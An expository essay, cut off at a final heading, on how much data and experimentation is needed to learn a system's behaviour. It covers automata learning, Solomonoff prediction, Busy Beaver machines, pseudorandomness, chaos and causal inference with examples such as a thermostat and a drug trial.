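Every press from a known state now leads to a known state, so the learner can work out the whole machine from the table. Pressing red cycles the machine through three states, and pressing blue leaves its state unchanged. The learner proposes this model and the teacher accepts it. The learner has tried 11 different sequences, including the reset with no presses, and proposed two models.

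For a machine with n states and k inputs, Worrell's upper limit on membership queries is

n²(k + 1) + n log₂ c,

where c is the length of the longest counterexample. The learner needs at most n equivalence queries, because every counterexample reveals at least one new state. For the three-state box, the limits are 30 membership queries and three equivalence queries. For the combination lock they are about 1,400 and 21, if the teacher always gives the shortest counterexample.

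### What the teacher has to know

The burglar needed half a million attempts to open a lock that L* can identify with about 1,400 membership queries. Most of the difference comes from the first equivalence query. The learner's first model is that the lock never opens, and the shortest counterexample, which the teacher returns, is the code itself.

Easwaran (2005), in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*, states the assumption that the teacher has a complete description of the machine and can compare any proposed model with it. This is reasonable in some software verification, where a program can search a known design for counterexamples. Someone studying an unfamiliar system has no such teacher to check a finished theory and supply a case in which it fails. They could run experiments, which correspond to membership queries, but Easwaran notes Angluin's earlier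 result that experiments alone are not enough for efficient learning, because some states are hard to reach.

A learner without a teacher can test its model on random sequences instead. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with this kind of approximate learning. If an algorithm proposes up to n models, ln(n/δ)/ε random tests of each are enough, by the same reasoning as the finite-class guarantee. For the three-state box, at 99% accuracy (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 410 tests per model.

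The learner gives up exactness in return. The formula gives about 604 tests for 21 states, and the hypothesis "the lock never opens" would pass all of them with a probability of 99.94%. The learner would then stop, having met its accuracy target without discovering that the lock has a code.

### Machines that nobody can reset

L* also assumes that the learner can reset the machine before each question. A robot exploring a building can't do this, but Rivest and Schapire found a way to learn without resets. According to Easwaran's review, they use a *homing sequence*, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in. Every finite-state machine has at least one. For Moore's four-state machine, a single press of red is enough.

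Suppose the learner presses red on that machine and the lamp goes from dark to lit. This result always leaves the machine in the same state, so the learner can run one membership query from there. It then presses red again, and whenever the result is "dark, then lit", it can run its next query from that state. The learner runs a separate copy of L* for each possible result of the homing sequence, and each copy uses the state after its result as the starting state. An n-state machine can produce at most n different results from the sequence, so there are at most n copies.

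The learner starts by guessing a homing sequence. If the guess is wrong, the same record can leave the machine in two different states. With high probability, the learner will eventually see the same experiment give different results after the same record. It then adds that experiment to its guess and starts again. The procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples, which a teacher still has to supply.

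An exception is the *permutation automaton*, in which no input takes two different states to the same next state. Rivest and Schapire needed no equivalence queries for these machines. The three-state counter is one of them, but Moore's machine isn't, because the input red takes both A and C to D. In a permutation automaton, every homing sequence also reveals where the run began, so Moore's difficulty with the starting state cannot arise.

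Ron and Rubinfeld's algorithms need neither the reset nor the teacher. They identify the machine exactly by choosing a path through it, and one of them tolerates random errors in the observed outputs. Their running time depends on the machine's *cover time*, the number of random steps that gives at least an even chance of visiting every state, wherever the walk begins. The algorithms are therefore practical when a random walk soon reaches every state. They do not help with the combination lock, because opening it even once by pressing keys at random takes about two million digits on average.

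### Enough data but too much computation

All these algorithms choose their inputs. A learner that only receives random sequences with their outputs needs surprisingly few of them for approximate prediction. To write down an n-state machine with two inputs and two outputs, one has to name two next states and one output for every state, which takes about

2n log₂ n + n bits.

For 21 states this is about 205 bits, so there are at most about 2²⁰⁵ candidate machines. By the finite-class guarantee, about 14,500 random examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. For 1,000 states the figure is about 1.45 million. The number of examples grows only slightly faster than the number of states.

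The guarantee holds only if the learner outputs a machine that fits the examples, and it gives no method for finding one. There are 2²⁰⁵ candidates, too many to check one by one. Gold and Angluin proved that finding the smallest machine consistent with given data is NP-hard. This does not by itself rule out fast learning, because a learner might predict well with a model of another form. For example, one class of simple logical formulas is hard to learn if the answer must be a formula of the same kind, but easy if it may take another form.

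Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, ruled out this escape for finite-state machines. Their argument starts from public-key cryptography, in which Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encode a message, but only she can decode the result. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encode as many messages of her own as she likes, and each coded text, paired with its original message, is a training example for Alice's decoding rule. The rule is compact because Alice's decoding program is small, so Kearns and Valiant call the learning problem "fair" as far as information is concerned. But if Eve could learn the rule from examples in a reasonable time, the cipher would not be secure.

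They simplified such decoding rules until finite-state machines could carry them out. A fast general method for learning these machines from examples would therefore break the RSA cipher, whatever form its models took, and even if it predicted only slightly better than a coin flip. So no such method exists if breaking RSA is hard, which is widely believed but unproven. If Alice and Bob had instead agreed on random bits in advance, Eve would fail for a different reason, because no short rule would produce the bits and her data would not contain the answer.

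*Fitting Finite Automata* confuses the number of samples a learner needs with the computing time it needs. It claims that passive learners need a number of samples exponential in the size of the machine, citing Kearns and Valiant, whose theorem is about computing time. The claim is true of exact identification, as the combination lock shows, but the review adopts the approximate standard, under which 14,500 examples are enough for a machine with 21 states. It does separate the two quantities for machines with random transitions, reporting a polynomial number of samples but a computing time exponential in the number of input symbols.

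Experiments can make up for a lack of computing power. With random tests in place of the teacher, L* meets, in polynomial time, the same approximate standard that Kearns and Valiant showed a passive learner cannot meet in polynomial time if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) observes that the two results together prove, under those assumptions, that experimentation helps.

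### Typical machines

Most machines, unlike ciphers, are not designed to be hard to learn. Freund and colleagues combined the worst case with the typical case by letting an adversary choose how the states are connected while a coin flip decides whether each state's lamp is lit. The learner cannot choose the inputs. It observes how the machine responds to random ones and, at each step, either predicts whether the lamp will be lit or outputs "don't know".

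Their first algorithm assumes that the machine returns to its starting state whenever the learner admits ignorance. For any wiring, and for all but a share δ of the ways the coins could fall, the algorithm never makes a wrong prediction. The expected number of times it admits ignorance, over an unlimited run, is at most proportional to

(n⁵/δ²) log(n/δ).

A second algorithm needs no reset and learns from one continuous run. It sometimes predicts wrongly, but its expected number of mistakes is still polynomial in n and 1/δ.

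The first method relies on a state's *signature*, Freund and colleagues' term for the complete list of outputs that follow every short sequence of inputs from that state. When coin flips decide the lamps, every state very probably has a different signature, so the learner can recognise states by what happens shortly after them. The coins need not be fair or independent, and an adversary may even choose each one's bias within limits. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin' had already implicitly solved the problem for machines whose wiring is also random, but random wiring tends to put all states within a few steps of one another, which makes learning much easier.

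For 21 states and δ = 5%, the polynomial bound exceeds a billion, although it's only an upper limit and the algorithm may do far better. It counts failed predictions, not the observations needed to learn the whole machine. The combination lock is unusual because its output is the same in 20 of its 21 states, but its wiring is allowed. If a coin flip set each state's output, the outputs would probably show how much of the code had been entered, much as clicks would. Someone watching random key presses would still wait about two million digits on average for the machine to reach its last state, and until then could not know what the lamp does there.

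## Why the data needed can exceed the complexity of the system

The code of the combination lock takes 20 bits to write down, yet someone watching random key presses waits for about two million digits on average before the lock opens. A famous theorem seems to rule out such gaps. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described an ideal predictor for any process that a computer can simulate. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts that 14 years later he proved a limit on its total error. Suppose a process outputs zeros and ones and takes K bits to describe. At every step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for a one and the true probability, and square it. Over an unlimited run, these squares add up on average to at most

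(ln 2 / 2) × K.

For a process of 1,000 bits, this is about 347.

### A vote among all programs

Solomonoff's predictor assigns a weight to every program that some fixed general-purpose computer can run. Before any data arrive, a program of L bits has weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data and Occam's razor, which favours simpler theories.

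When the process involves no chance, the predictor can make at most K wrong guesses, or 1,000 for a process of 1,000 bits. At each step, the remaining programs predict the next symbol, and the predictor follows the weighted majority. It then discards every program that was wrong. Each time the majority is wrong, the total weight falls by at least half. The true program is never discarded, so the total can't fall below that program's weight of 2⁻ᴷ. Since the total starts at 1 or less, it can halve at most K times.

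For processes that involve chance, the predictor averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Let μ(x) be the probability that the true process gives to a record x, and ξ(x) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the candidate processes give to it. The true process is one of the candidates, and none of the others can contribute less than zero, so

ξ(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ μ(x).

The true process therefore never gives a record, however long, more than 2ᴷ times the probability that the predictor gives it. The logarithm of that ratio is at most K ln 2 and is a sum with one term for each symbol. By a standard inequality, each term is on average at least twice the squared error at that step, which gives the factor of one half in Solomonoff's limit. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) states the limit with this factor. The 2011 treatise omits the factor because its formula adds up the squared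 errors for both symbols.

The figure of 347 is a sum of squared errors, which can be converted into a number of observations. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so on average at most about 34,700 errors are that large or larger, which is one in 20 symbols in a record of 693,000. If the process is deterministic, 1,000 wrong guesses are one in 20 after 20,000 symbols. These are modest amounts of data for such a general method.

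The theorem does not determine when the errors happen. According to the treatise, it does not guarantee that any particular prediction will be right, and a long, simple sequence may suddenly become complex. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* adds that only the expected total is limited, so an unlucky record may cause more errors.

A related theorem limits future errors. After n observations, the limit depends on the number of bits needed to describe the process to someone who already has those observations, plus a small term that depends on n. The treatise's example is a process that repeatedly shows the same million-bit picture. At first the limit is close to a million, but after one showing, "repeat the picture" is a complete description and few further errors are possible. A much longer record of another process may lower the limit far less.

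### A wait of 47 million steps

A *Turing machine* is a simple computer that reads and writes zeros and ones on an endless tape. It has a few internal states and a table with one entry for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry either halts the machine or specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. With five states, the table has ten entries, each with 2 × 2 × 5 + 1 = 21 options. There are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible five-state machines, so specifying one takes about 44 bits.

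Some of these machines run forever, and the rest halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the longest run of any five-state machine that halts, starting from a tape of zeros, is 47,176,870 steps. Software checked every step of the proof.

Suppose this machine makes one step a second inside a closed box, and a light on the box stays on while it runs. The light will stay on for about 546 days. Each second it stays on, a watcher can rule out only the machines that would have halted at that step. But 20¹⁰ of the possible tables, or 61%, contain no instruction to halt, so the watcher can never rule those out while the light is on. Until the last second, the watcher has gained at most 0.7 of the 44 bits. When the light goes out, only the machines that halt at that step remain possible.

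This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, because a predictor that always expects the light to stay on makes one mistake in 18 months, well within the theorem's limit. But a watcher learns almost nothing from that success about whether the machine will ever stop.

If the watcher could see the tape and the internal state, every step would show a table entry, as in the cellular automaton. The watcher would have the full table once the machine had used all ten entries, but the machine's long-run behaviour might still be hard to foresee. Blanchard and colleagues describe a five-state machine that enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

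A sixth state adds only about 12 bits to the description. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a wiki page by the online group behind the five-state proof, one six-state machine halts after more than

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. To build the number above, one starts with a tower of slightly more than eight tens, uses the result as the height of a second tower, and uses that result as the height of a third. This record dates from June 2025, and the true maximum may be higher, because on 30 October 2026 the group still had 1,303 six-state machines to settle.

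No computable function of a machine's number of states gives an upper bound on how long a machine of that size can run before halting. If one did, we could determine whether any machine halts by calculating the bound for its size and running it for that many steps. Alan Turing proved that no general method for this exists. So no formula can take the length of a system's description and return a time after which the system will show no new behavior.

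Even rules that summarise a machine's behaviour well may not show whether it ever halts. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that an AI system built on Google's Gemini found and proved compact rules for 11 six-state machines. Each rule covers many steps at once, but it is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines halts.

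Researchers found these machines by searching for the most extreme cases, and most systems can be observed doing everything they do much sooner. But ordinary systems can also require a long wait. The lamp box with its heat-sensitive switch, for example, behaves regularly until the first hot day.

### Predictors that are larger than the system

A predictor of a two-state system may need infinitely many states. The standard example is the *simple nonunifilar source*. "Nonunifilar" means that someone who knows the current state and sees the output may still not know the next state.

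A hypothetical box is in state A or state B and tosses a hidden fair coin every second. In state A, its lamp stays dark, and the box moves to B only on heads. In state B, heads makes the lamp flash and returns the box to A, while tails leaves the lamp dark and the box in B. A watcher who sees a flash therefore knows that the box is now in A.

After n dark seconds, the box may still be in A, or it may have moved to B during any one of those n seconds. These n + 1 histories are equally likely, and the box is in B in n of them. Since a box in B flashes half the time, the chance of a flash in the next second is

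n / (2(n + 1)).

| Dark seconds since the last flash | Chance of a flash in the next second | Average time between dark spells at least this long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 1/3 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 3/8 | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 5/11 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 10/21 | 2.3 days |
| 30 | 15/31 | 4.4 years |

The chance is different for every n, so a perfect predictor has to keep counting. A learner that estimates each chance separately would need years of data to fill in the thirtieth row of its table. In practice, a predictor that stops counting at ten is almost as good, because the chances soon approach one half. A learner whose hypothesis class includes boxes with hidden coin tosses can also avoid the long table, since the two-state description has only a few probabilities to fit. The large amount of data is needed only when the box is described solely by its visible history.

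Having too little memory is a worse problem, because an observer then mistakes regularities for randomness. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (2003), by the physicists James Crutchfield and David Feldman, shows how this happens. An observer of the flashing box who remembers nothing knows only that the lamp flashes in one second out of four, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.81 bits per second. Unlimited memory would reduce the uncertainty to 0.68 bits per second, so the difference is regularity that the observer without memory mistakes for chance.

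An observer with too little memory can mistake a fully predictable system for a random one. Suppose a lamp repeats the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, one symbol per second. These are the colours of the eight-cell ring that contained every neighbourhood once. To someone who remembers the last two seconds, the lamp looks like a fair coin, because each pair of symbols is followed equally often by a 0 and a 1. Someone who remembers three seconds can predict it without error. More data would only make the first observer more certain that the coin was fair. Longer memory requires more data, because there are about a million possible records of 20 seconds, and a learner that treats each one separately has to see them all. Accordingly, Crutchfield and Feldman find that observers mistake structure for randomness particularly when data sets are small.

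### Short seeds and long outputs

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random number, the seed, into a much longer output. A generator is secure if no feasible computation can distinguish its output from coin tosses. The seed and the program completely describe the output, and together they may take up only a few thousand bits.

Suppose the observer knows the program but not the 128-bit seed. There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds. If the output of a wrong seed behaves like coin tosses, it matches m observed bits with probability 2⁻ᵐ. After 148 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a million, so the data almost certainly determine all of the generator's later output.

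A computer that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If the generator is secure, there is no feasible shortcut, and even after a trillion bits the observer's predictions are practically no better than guesses. No amount of data is therefore enough for an observer with realistic computing power, even though 148 bits contain the information needed to identify the seed. Kearns and Valiant used ciphers in the same way to show that learning finite-state machines can be infeasible even with enough examples.

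The argument depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers rely on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, recall that efficient prediction for most programs, as opposed to all of them, is possible exactly when there are no one-way functions. They then show what would follow if another problem were easy, namely estimating how long a program has to be to produce a given string within a time limit. In that case an efficient algorithm could predict the output of every efficient program, including programs that use chance. For a program of s bits, it needs a record whose length is proportional to

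s / (ε²δ),

where ε is the tolerated error in the predicted probabilities and δ the share of steps at which the error may be larger. The conversion of Solomonoff's limit into 693,000 symbols follows the same formula, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the assumption were true, efficient prediction would therefore take no more data than ideal prediction, apart from a constant factor.

The assumption is strong, since it would make secure generators impossible. The algorithm is also efficient only in a loose sense. The proven limit on its running time is a polynomial in t^(1/δ), where t is the program's own running time. If larger errors are allowed at only one step in 20, δ is 1/20 and the limit is a polynomial in t^20.

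### Noise and chaos

Random disturbances increase the amount of data needed to learn every detail of a system. Estimating how often a roughly fair coin shows heads to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 tosses. Estimating it to within 0.001 takes about 960,000, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses. Each additional binary digit of the coin's bias adds one bit to its description but quadruples the data needed, so ten more digits require about a million times as much data.

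Solomonoff's theorem allows for this because small errors in a probability hardly affect predictions. After m tosses, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the total over all tosses grows very slowly. When the bias can take any value on a continuous scale, the treatise gives a limit on the total error that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. A predictor can therefore perform very well long before anyone knows the coin's bias to many digits.

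Noise has a similar effect on learning rules. When all the examples are labeled correctly, a single contradiction rules out a candidate, and the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε. If some labels are randomly wrong, any one contradiction may be due to a wrong label, so the learner has to compare how often each candidate fails. Hirahara and Nanashima note that the number of examples needed is then generally proportional to s/ε². Getting within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy therefore takes about 100 times as many examples as it would with correct labels, ignoring constant factors.

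In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Each step also doubles any error in the starting number. If an instrument measures that number to one part in a thousand, the error covers the whole range after about ten steps. An instrument a thousand times as precise adds only about ten steps before this happens. If the extra precision had to come from averaging noisy readings of the same starting number, those ten steps would require about a million times as many readings.

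Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe this as a logarithmic return on better measurement and give weather forecasting as an example. Large simulations predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days their forecasts are worse than guesses based on the local historical climate.

An observer may even know a chaotic rule exactly and still be unable to predict the next observation. Suppose someone sees only whether the number in the doubling rule is in the upper or lower half of its range. This reveals the number's first binary digit after the point, and doubling then drops that digit and shifts the next one into its place. If the starting number is random, its digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the digits already seen don't help predict the rest.

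Solomonoff's predictor would soon give both outcomes a probability close to 50%. Under the theorem, this counts as almost no error, because the theorem only limits how much worse the predictor does than someone who knows the true probabilities, and both can often be wrong. A deterministic description of one particular run would have to include all the digits of the starting number, which no finite description can do if that number is random.

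Long-run averages can still be predictable. In the doubling rule, the number is in the upper half of its range about half the time for nearly every starting value. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems, the statistics also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

### What the theorem leaves out

Solomonoff's theorem covers only the sequence that the predictor receives. As long as the operator of the lamp box presses red and blue together, "lit when red is down" and "lit when blue is down" predict the same sequence. The ideal predictor forecasts that sequence well whichever rule has more weight, but even a very low limit on its errors there doesn't guarantee that it would correctly predict what happens if someone presses blue alone.

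The description length K also depends on the computer that runs the programs. A program for one computer can run on another with a translator, so the two values of K can differ by as much as the translator's length. For a process of a million bits, a 500-bit translator hardly matters. The cellular automaton's table takes only eight bits, so the theorem would limit the total squared error to about 3, but the translator could raise that limit to 176. For very small systems, the theorem guarantees little until the computer is specified.

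A contrived choice of computer makes this worse, because for any string one can design a computer on which that string has a one-bit program. The 2011 treatise calls this a philosophical nuisance and proposes allowing only "natural" computers, which lack such built-in biases, but it acknowledges that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". The choice of computer is in effect an inductive bias that the user supplies before seeing any data.

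The most serious limitation is that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually output. The treatise defends the predictor as a "gold standard" that practical methods can approximate, much as chess programs approximate a complete search of the game. Legg (2006) notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the known approximations use data significantly less efficiently. In a simplified case, a method always predicts with the shortest program that fits the record, and each wrong guess may eliminate only that program. The method may then make nearly 2ᴷ wrong guesses before it reaches the true program, whereas the weighted vote made at most K.

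Legg also proved that a computable predictor cannot be both simple and very general. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is then wrong at every step, however much data it has received. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor itself, so a predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a description of up to n bits must have a description of about n bits or more. The limit also applies to predictors that use chance, because a similar program can keep their success rate close to that of random guessing.

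Some predictors of about n bits do meet this standard. Legg's example has built into it the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough output, then predicts using one whose output matches the record. No general method can compute this number for every n, for the same reason that none can decide which Turing machines halt. The predictor cannot get the number from the sequence either, so the designer has to supply it, and more data cannot replace it. Legg also shows that for n above roughly 1,000, mathematicians working in a given formal system could not prove that any particular predictor meets the standard.

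These results are less discouraging for ordinary systems than they sound. Simple predictors can learn many complicated sequences, such as a long random string that repeats forever. Legg also shows that the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. If some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n, a single small predictor can learn the sequence. For the 100th symbol, that allows about 10³⁰ steps, far more than a computer or a simple machine would take. But this predictor is small but very slow. After 100 observations, it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each to make its next prediction.

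## What watching leaves undecided and experiments can settle

Some questions about a system can't be answered by watching it, even with unlimited data and computing power. Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each lit or dark every second, and they match 90% of the time. A hidden coin toss might decide X, while a wire makes Y copy X with a 10% chance of error, or the coin might decide Y, while the wire makes X copy Y with the same chance of error. Either way, both lamps are lit in 45% of seconds, both are dark in 45%, and only one is lit in the remaining 10%. Because each second is independent of the others, any record, however long, is equally probable under both explanations.

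An experiment can decide between them. When someone holds X lit, Y will be lit 90% of the time if X drives Y, but only half the time, as before, if Y drives X. Ten seconds are usually enough to tell the difference.

The tie doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Writing P(y | x) for the probability of y given x, one can split the probability of any pair of values in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

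A mechanism running in either direction could have produced any pattern seen between two variables. Extra assumptions can show which direction is right. For example, if Y is a curved function of X plus noise independent of X, then X is usually not a function of Y plus noise independent of Y. But an observer needs some reason to believe the mechanism has this form.

With three variables, watching sometimes reveals a direction. If X drives Y and Y drives Z, then X and Z are correlated, but the correlation disappears among seconds in which Y has the same value. The same happens if the chain runs backwards, or if Y drives both of the others. But if X and Z independently drive Y, they are uncorrelated overall and usually correlated among seconds in which Y is lit. Causal graphs that imply the same overall and conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*, and passive data cannot distinguish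 them without further assumptions. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count 25 loop-free graphs on three variables. These fall into 11 groups of equivalent graphs.

When every variable has a direct link to every other, observation can't distinguish between the possible causal orderings. Twenty variables have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so identifying the correct one takes about 61 bits of information that observation can't supply. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies this kind of shortfall in general by bounding how much information answers about interventions add to answers about observations.

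### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. The first, *seeing*, covers what one observation indicates about another. The second, *doing*, covers what would happen if someone intervened. The third, *imagining*, covers what would have happened if things had gone differently, given what did happen.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses two dice to illustrate the distinction between seeing and doing. Anyone who sees that the dice add up to two knows that their difference is zero. But if someone announces a total of two without looking at the dice, the chance of a zero difference is still one in six.

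In their invented medical example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all non-resistant patients die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of non-resistant patients survive.

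| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival when doctors decide as usual | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone, or no one, gets the drug | 25% | 40% |

The drug looks helpful in the hospital's records because doctors mostly give it to resistant patients. Making everyone take it would lower survival.

Experiments also can't always show what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, since no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

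Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are typical. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* covers models with a finite number of variables, no causal loops and possibly some randomness. For almost every such model, another gives all the same answers at one level but different answers at the next. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) specifies that the exceptions have measure zero, which roughly means that a model picked at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being one.

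Records can still answer some causal questions under the theorem. Suppose the hospital knows that, apart from chance, its doctors decide who gets the drug by blood pressure alone. It can then compare patients with the same blood pressure. Among those with high blood pressure, 100% survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the rest, the figures are about 2% and 31%. Weighting these by the size of the two groups gives overall survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it, the same as in the experiment. But the survival records don't show how the doctors decide, so the hospital has to learn that from another source.

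*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that experiments can also answer questions about what would have happened, when no chance is involved. Someone who has tried all eight button combinations on the lamp box at 20 °C can say what the lamp would have done a minute ago if the operator had pressed blue alone. The paper also notes that researchers often defend a causal assumption by saying that it excludes only a measure-zero set of models. The household thermostat shows why this defence can fail.

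### The thermostat

*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) examines *faithfulness*, the assumption that there is "no causation without correlation". Many methods need it to find causes in passive data. A cause might affect something by two routes that cancel exactly, leaving no correlation, but these methods assume that this is too unlikely to matter. Kennaway objects that such cancellation is routine in control systems, whose function is to produce it.

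Suppose each kilowatt of heating keeps a house 5 °C warmer than the air outdoors, and a thermostat is set to 20 °C.

| Outdoors | Heater | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 2 kW | 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 4 kW | 20 °C |
| −10 °C | 6 kW | 20 °C |

The record shows no correlation between the heater and the indoor temperature, although the heater is what keeps the house warm. It does show a perfect relationship between the heater and the outdoor temperature, which the thermostat does not measure. The formula

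indoors = 20 + c × (outdoors + 5 × heater − 20)

fits every row for any value of c, because the bracket is always zero. With c = 1 it describes the real house, and with c = 0 neither the heater nor the weather has any effect. To find out which is right, one can disconnect the thermostat and fix the heater at 4 kW on a night at −10 °C. The real house will cool to 10 °C.

Real thermostats let the temperature drift slightly before they respond, and Kennaway simulated a controller of this kind for 1,000 seconds against random disturbances. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it controlled and −0.999 with the disturbances. Longer runs and different controller settings did not change the pattern, as long as the disturbances varied slowly compared with the controller's response. Tests for faithfulness could not have detected the problem, because the data were faithful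 to a causal graph other than the real one.

Exact readings would have revealed more than correlations, since the controlled variable was the output plus the disturbance. But when Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the correlation between the controlled variable and the sum of the output and the measured part of the disturbance fell from 1 to 0.13.

Control systems also complicate experiments. If someone puts a candle next to the thermostat, the rest of the room gets colder, because the thermostat turns the furnace down. An experimenter who didn't know about the thermostat might think the furnace detects candles. A failed intervention can still be informative. If opening a window barely changes the temperature, something is probably controlling the temperature.

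### Inputs that vary enough

Disconnecting the thermostat is not enough to tell two houses apart if the heater then stays at one setting. Let x be how many degrees warmer a house is than the outdoor air, and u the heater's power in kilowatts. Each hour, x changes to ax + bu. A leaky house might have a = 0.5 and b = 2.5, and a well-insulated one a = 0.8 and b = 1. If both start 20 degrees warmer than outdoors and their heaters are fixed at 4 kW, both stay at that temperature and their records are identical. An hour after the heaters are turned off, the leaky house is 10 degrees warmer than outdoors and the insulated one is 16 degrees warmer.

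Control engineers have a precise condition for how much an input must vary. An input is *persistently exciting* of order K if no single linear equation holds for every run of K consecutive values. A constant input has only order 1, because each value equals the one before. An input that alternates between on and off has only order 2, because each value equals the one two steps earlier.

In 2005 Jan Willems and colleagues published a result, now known as the fundamental lemma, that shows what this condition guarantees. It applies to linear systems that do not change over time and are *controllable*, meaning that suitable inputs can steer them into any internal state. If such a system has n hidden state variables and the input has order n + L, then every sequence of inputs and outputs of length L that the system can produce is a weighted sum of windows from that one record. In the words of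 *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020), such a record, if free of noise, captures "all the behavior of a linear system".

The amount of data needed can be small. According to *A note on input signal generators* (2026), a record of T inputs can reach an order of at most (T + 1)/2. With three hidden variables and sequences of ten steps, the required order is 13, so 25 well-chosen inputs can be enough. The burglar could not use this shortcut because the combination lock, which also had a hidden state, was not linear.

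According to the same note, the record is never sufficient if the order is below L, and is typically insufficient for some starting states if the order is between L and n + L. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) shows that an order below n + L is enough for some systems, and that several short records can replace one long one.

The condition is also a yes-or-no test, which makes it too lenient in practice. A heater whose power varies irregularly by a thousandth of a watt passes it, although an ordinary thermometer could not detect the effect. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) therefore also measures how strongly an input excites the system.

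### How many experiments

When the causal graph itself is unknown, Eberhardt and colleagues calculate how many experiments are needed to find it. In each experiment, the researcher picks some of the N variables and sets them at random, independently of everything else. Passive observation counts as an experiment with no variables set. If there is no limit on how many variables the researcher can set at once, the number of experiments that is always enough, and sometimes necessary, is

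log₂ N + 1,

with the logarithm rounded down. If the researcher can set only one variable at a time, the number is N − 1 for more than two variables.

Setting X at random removes every other influence on X. If Y still varies with X no matter which other variables are held constant, then X directly causes Y. If not, either Y causes X or there is no direct link between them, and passive observation shows which. To find all the direct causes, it is therefore enough to have one passive experiment and a set of experiments in which, for each pair of variables, at least one experiment sets exactly one of the two. For example, eight variables can be numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment sets all variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so these three experiments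 cover every pair. With passive observation, that makes four experiments, compared with seven if only one variable can be set at a time.

To identify the causal relations among 1,024 variables, a researcher who can set any number of them at once needs at most 11 experiments. Setting only one at a time raises that to 1,023, and setting up to 16 at a time brings it to 191. Choosing its questions made Angluin's L* efficient in much the same way.

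These figures are for kinds of experiment, each of which may take thousands of trials. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that the data show perfectly which variables are independent, that no unmeasured variable influences two or more of the measured ones, that the sample is unbiased and that there is no feedback. The thermostat violates the last assumption. For systems with unmeasured common causes, they conjecture that N experiments on single variables, or about 2 log₂ N on groups of variables, would be enough.

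### Must a good regulator be a model?

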